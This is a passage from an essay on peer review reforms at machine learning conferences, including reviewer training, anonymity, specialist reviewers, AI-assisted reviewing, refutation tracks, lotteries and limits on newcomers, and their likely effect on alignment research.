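Trials of reviewer training have mostly found no effect. In a trial published in 2002, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent some of its lower-rated reviewers the editors' ratings of their reports and a short description of a good review. Among the 35 reviewers who stayed in the trial, average ratings fell by 0.13 points on a five-point scale for those who got feedback and rose by 0.16 for the others. Neither change was statistically significant. A second trial, with 95 reviewers, added an example of an excellent review and found almost no difference between the groups.

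The journal then tried mentoring, a much more intensive approach. Over four years it randomly gave some of its 50 new reviewers an experienced mentor for their first three reviews. Editors rated the mentored group's reviews at about 3.5 and the others' at 3.4, again too close to tell apart. A training workshop at the *BMJ* made reviewers more confident, but editors rated their reviews no higher.

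These trials were small, and editors' ratings are a doubtful measure of review quality, since padded reviews earned higher ratings at NeurIPS. Training may therefore work better than it appears to. But a successful course would probably teach reviewers to apply the field's existing standards more consistently, including any that put a method at a disadvantage.

Checklists have a similar limit. Aczel et al. report that reproducibility checklists at AI conferences seem to lead researchers to share more code and data, though few researchers have tested them. A checklist can remind a reviewer to look for a missing proof or dataset, but it gives little help in deciding whether a question about idealised agents is worth asking.

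### Hiding authors' names

Hiding authors' names changes reviewers' recommendations. Tomkins and colleagues (2017) tested this at a computer science conference where each paper had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Reviewers who could see the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

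Results elsewhere vary. Blank (1991) found that the *American Economic Review* accepted fewer papers when it hid authors' names, and that authors from mid-ranked institutions were the most affected. At the *BMJ*, reviewers who couldn't see names were less likely to recommend rejection. Whether or not they saw names, reviewers mentioned only about two of the eight errors the researchers had planted.

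Boudreau concludes that names affect decisions but that hiding them hasn't made reviewers more accurate. The experiments can't show whether reviewers who favour a famous author are being unfair or reasonably treating the author's record as a clue to quality.

The main machine learning conferences already hide authors' names from reviewers, so alignment researchers have most of the protection that anonymity offers. Anonymity doesn't prevent objections to a paper's method, because a reviewer who thinks theorems about agents don't belong at ICML can object to them without knowing who proved them.

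STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing that might suit some alignment theorists, will stop hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2027. Its organisers want authors to take responsibility for their work now that AI can write papers its users don't understand, and they expect names to make conflicts of interest easier to avoid. If the result from Tomkins and colleagues applies to STOC, the change will favour well-known mathematicians who take up alignment over unknown ones.

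### Changing who reviews

In the medical school experiment, a reviewer's closeness to a proposal's subject shifted the score by almost a point out of ten. Few procedural reforms have had a comparable effect on scores, but showing reviewers what others think is one of them. Lane and colleagues (2022) showed reviewers invented scores presented as their peers', and nearly all of them moved their own scores toward the invented ones. Scores can therefore change a lot without anyone learning more about the work. A lone specialist who likes an unusual paper might likewise lower their score after reading three hostile reviews.

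Neither experiment had an independent measure of which work deserved a high score. The experiments are evidence that changing the reviewers leads to different verdicts, but not better ones. A conference that tries this should check whether its verdicts improve.

**Specialist area chairs.** No experiment has tested the effect of using different area chairs. A specialist could replace an unsuitable reviewer or discount a demand for experiments in a paper that needs none. Much of the benefit would probably come from choosing better reviewers, since Xu and colleagues found that a paper's topic made little difference to the decision after accounting for reviewers' scores.

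In a very small field, though, a specialist chair would have a lot of power. With perhaps 25 agent foundations submissions a year across ten conferences, one person could easily oversee all of a conference's papers in the field, and that person's taste would matter far more than a single gatekeeper's usually does. Having two chairs with different views swap papers or take turns would reduce this risk.

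**Reserved reviewers.** A conference could guarantee each paper in a small subfield one specialist among its reviewers. For 25 papers this would take only five people with five papers each, though conflicts of interest would raise the number. With the invented probabilities from the earlier example, in which a paper needs two favourable reviews out of three, one specialist is a better compromise than two:

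| Reviewers | Good paper, sympathetic specialists | Weak paper, sympathetic specialists | Good paper, strict specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, 10% specialists in the pool | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| One specialist and two others | 34% | 8% | 50% |
| Two specialists and one other | 50% | 21% | 34% |

If authors submit equal numbers of good and weak papers and the specialists are sympathetic, weak papers make up about 19% of acceptances with one specialist reviewer and 29% with two. One specialist also does less damage than two if specialists turn out to be stricter than other reviewers. With one specialist, the area chair would still get an informed opinion on whether the paper's central idea is new.

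**Published committee composition.** Conferences could publish how many of their reviewers and area chairs work on each subject. Outsiders could then check whether a subfield has enough reviewers and whether its papers do better when it has more, though this wouldn't directly change any verdict. Yang (2025), an ICML position paper, argues more broadly for opening up reviewing. Totals by subject would be safer than a list of names, because economists were less willing to review for the *Journal of Public Economics* when it proposed to post how quickly they did so.

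### AI-assisted reviewing

ICML tested two policies on reviewers' use of language models this year in a randomised experiment, which Kim and colleagues describe. The conservative policy banned any use. The permissive policy let reviewers use a language model to understand a paper and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. For 7,041 main-track papers, the authors insisted on the conservative policy. The organisers randomly assigned 10% of the other 16,877 papers to the conservative policy.

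| Outcome | Conservative policy (1,686 papers) | Permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

With groups of this size, the policy is unlikely to have changed the acceptance rate by more than about three percentage points. A second comparison used 940 papers that each had some reviewers randomly assigned to each policy. The two groups of reviewers gave scores that differed by an average of 0.002 points.

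However, the experiment tested rules rather than actual AI use, and many reviewers broke the rules. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Papers under the permissive policy could also have some reviewers who were under the conservative one. The two groups of papers therefore differed less in AI use than the rules suggest, and a bigger difference might have had a bigger effect. Kim and colleagues also report averages across all subjects. Even if AI help lowered the scores of agent foundations papers, there would be far too few of them to move the average.

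Other venues are giving AI a more direct role in reviewing. In July, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) began an experiment in which every submission gets one AI review limited to soundness. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, planned to release an AI review to authors alongside the human reviews in November. Boudreau expects automation to help mainly with filtering out flawed work, because that depends on standards people can write down.

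AI can also comment on reviews. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that ICLR used in 2025. An earlier randomised trial of the tool, covering more than 20,000 reviews, found that about a quarter of reviewers who received its suggestions revised their reviews, which became clearer and more informative. One reviewer had written that a paper's focus made ICLR seem an unsuitable venue, and the tool prompted the reviewer to say which aspects didn't fit. Such prompts could help alignment theorists, because a specific objection is easier to answer than a vague one. But clearer reasons don't necessarily lead to different decisions.

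#### Would shared models make tastes more uniform?

If most reviewers consult the same few models, their opinions could become more alike. This would hurt unusual papers, which now benefit from disagreement among reviewers when they are resubmitted. Suppose 30% of reviewers would like a paper that needs two favourable reviews out of three. If reviewers judge independently, its chance of acceptance is 22% at one conference and 52% over three. Now suppose every reviewer follows the same model, which rates 30% of such papers favourably and always gives the same paper the same rating. The chance of acceptance is then 30% at the first conference and still 30% over three.

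Real models don't always give a paper the same score. In *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), researchers at the University of Auckland had several models review ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score every time for only 56.5% of papers. But a model whose scores vary can still rate one kind of paper lower on average. When GPT-4o mini ranked ICLR submissions in the experiment described earlier, it accepted 12% of learning theory papers, while the human reviewers had accepted 50%. If many reviewers relied on a model with that preference, replacing the reviewers wouldn't remove the preference.

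The ICML data weakly suggest that AI hasn't yet made reviewers of the same paper agree more. If it had, papers' average scores should have spread further apart under the permissive policy, because differences between reviewers would cancel out less. The standard deviation of those averages was 0.72 under that policy and 0.74 under the conservative one. But AI might also have pushed all scores toward the middle, hiding the effect. A conference could test this properly by comparing how much reviewers agree under each policy, separately for theory and experiments.

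### Reforms that nobody has tried on verdicts

#### A track for refutations

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that conferences have no good way to correct a flawed paper after accepting it. Authors rarely withdraw papers, and critics post on blogs and social media, where nobody referees the dispute. Even a critique in a respected online journal received only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

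Their examples include prize winners, such as a study that won a 2022 ICML outstanding paper award. It claimed that a way of condensing training data also protects privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive alternative, and that one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than its conclusion.

That second objection needed no experiment, so a refutation track could give conceptual researchers a way to publish at the main conferences. An alignment theorist could show that a published safety claim doesn't follow from its evidence. NeurIPS already has a category for negative results, but a refutation track would make criticism of a particular paper a normal contribution. It would help agent foundations less, since the main conferences publish few papers on the subject to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the criticised authors take part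 in the review, which is fair to those authors but could let them obstruct a valid critique. A pilot would show whether editors can keep such disputes civil.

#### Reproducibility rules for safety claims

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for papers that claim an advanced model is safe enough to release. Companies often publish a summary score but withhold the prompts, scoring rules or model version that others would need to check it.

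Under the proposal, authors would list each such claim and place it in one of three tiers. They would publish the materials if that were safe. If publication could help someone misuse the model, a confidential panel would inspect the materials instead. Authors who couldn't allow an inspection could still mention the result, but not as support for a conclusion such as "below the danger threshold".

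This reform could make acceptance more meaningful to policymakers, who rely on peer review because they can't check technical claims themselves. It would hardly affect theorists, and the burden would fall mainly on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which made up only 0.5% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Companies might respond by publishing even more of this work on their own websites. NeurIPS would also have to find qualified people for the confidential panel, and many of them may work for the companies or have ties to them.

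#### Lotteries among borderline papers

A conference could accept the clearly good papers, reject the clearly bad ones and draw lots among the rest. Evidence from grant funders suggests that little would be lost. Boudreau reports that when the US National Science Foundation had proposals reviewed twice, the two sets of assessments had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7. The reviewers could recognise quality to some extent and disagreed mostly about proposals near the cut-off. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) found that discussion made two grant panels no more consistent than averaging their members' separate scores did. New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards some grants by lottery among proposals that pass a basic check.

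A lottery for borderline papers would remove any bias from those decisions but not from the reviewers' scores. Suppose the scores clearly favor accepting 20% of papers that use method A and 10% of equally good papers that use method B, and another 20% of each are borderline. If area chairs accept 60% of the borderline A papers and 40% of the borderline B papers, the final acceptance rates are 32% and 18%. A lottery that accepts half of the borderline papers would change the rates to 30% and 20%, which narrows the gap only from 14 percentage points to 10.

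A lottery would also prevent area chairs from rescuing an unusual paper they recognise as important. For alignment, it would make the most sense at a conference where borderline decisions clearly favour some methods, but the evidence that this happens at ICLR is weak.

### Limits on newcomers

Some of this year's reforms could make entry harder for the people who might broaden alignment research. For its 2027 conference, ICLR lets each author submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer must have had at least one paper accepted at any of 25 conferences and journals in machine learning, language processing, computer vision, AI and robotics. If authors exceed the limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random.

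The list contains no mathematics, philosophy or economics journals, and it omits STOC and the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. A Fields medallist who had never published at a listed venue would count as a newcomer. ICLR had no such limit for 2026, but it defined qualified reviewers more narrowly, so some people who have published only at AAAI or a vision conference are now better off.

ICLR has good reasons for a limit. By STOC's figures, ICLR submissions rose from about 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. ICLR attributes much of the recent growth across the field to papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors. At ICLR 2026, about 40% of these papers had an author who submitted more than one of them. AI has also made it easy to produce papers that their authors can't defend. When a TMLR editor invited authors to discuss ten submissions headed for rejection, most couldn't answer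 basic questions about their work.

The rule does not affect a mathematician with a single paper, but it lowers the chance of at least one acceptance for a mathematician with three. If each paper has a 15% chance, roughly half of ICLR's usual rate, and the decisions are independent, that chance falls from 39% to 15%. A good mathematician may have better odds, since many papers in this group were poor. The limit also ends after one acceptance, and a paper in AAAI's alignment track or in TMLR would count, so a theorist could qualify there first.

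The quickest way around the limit is to add a co-author who has already published at a listed venue and will review. This could produce useful collaborations between philosophers and machine learning researchers. It would also make newcomers depend on established researchers, and ICLR's organizers worry that some of those researchers will accept authorship of work they didn't do.

CVPR, a large computer vision conference, has copied the one-paper limit for 2027. The *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) is stricter about newcomers. It covers ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language processing conferences. Since October, a paper has had to enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity unless a qualified reviewer or chair serves on its behalf. That person doesn't have to be an author but must vouch for the paper. The organisers considered letting each newcomer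 submit one paper without providing a reviewer, but decided they lacked the capacity, because most authors who had provided no reviewer had submitted only one paper.

ICLR could keep most of the benefit of its limit and reduce the harm to outsiders by counting publications in established journals from other fields. Researchers who qualify this way might not be ready to review ordinary machine learning papers, but ICLR could ask them to review only theory or philosophy close to their own work. Its program chairs already invite suggestions for the list and may grant exceptions to the reviewing requirement. ICLR will announce its 2027 decisions on December 9 and plans to share data on how its new policies worked. Breaking that data down by authors' field would show whether the limit mostly stopped careless papers or also kept out mathematicians and philosophers.

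The table compares the reforms by their evidence and their likely effect on alignment research.

| Reform | Evidence | Expected effect on alignment research | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying reviewers | Two experiments: more or faster reviews, same judgements | Small, unless the money recruits scarce specialists | High cost for each extra review |
| Training and checklists | Several small trials, mostly with no measurable effect | Little | Reinforces standards that disadvantage some methods |
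| Hiding authors' names | Many experiments: changes verdicts, with no proven gain in accuracy | Protects unknown authors but not unpopular methods | Reviewers may guess names in small fields |
| Specialist area chairs | None directly; experiments on reviewers suggest an effect | Better choice of reviewers for unusual papers | One person's taste decides for a whole subfield |
| One reserved specialist per paper | Reviewer expertise changes scores; better verdicts not shown | Could raise or lower acceptance, with better-informed reviews | Favouritism or extra strictness |
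| Publishing committee composition | No trial | Makes shortages of reviewers visible | Discourages volunteers if it names them |
| Limited AI assistance | One large experiment: almost no average effect on scores or decisions | Unknown for particular methods | Shared models spread one taste |
| Refutation track | No trial | Gives critical and conceptual work a place | Personal disputes |
| Reproducibility rules for safety claims | No trial | Makes claims about advanced models easier to trust | Companies publish elsewhere |
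| Lottery among borderline papers | Grant panels disagree most near the cut-off | Slightly narrows gaps between methods | Removes an area chair's power to rescue a paper |
| Limits on newcomers | No trial; ICLR's 2026 data show lower acceptance for this group | Slows entry from mathematics and philosophy | Dependence on established co-authors |
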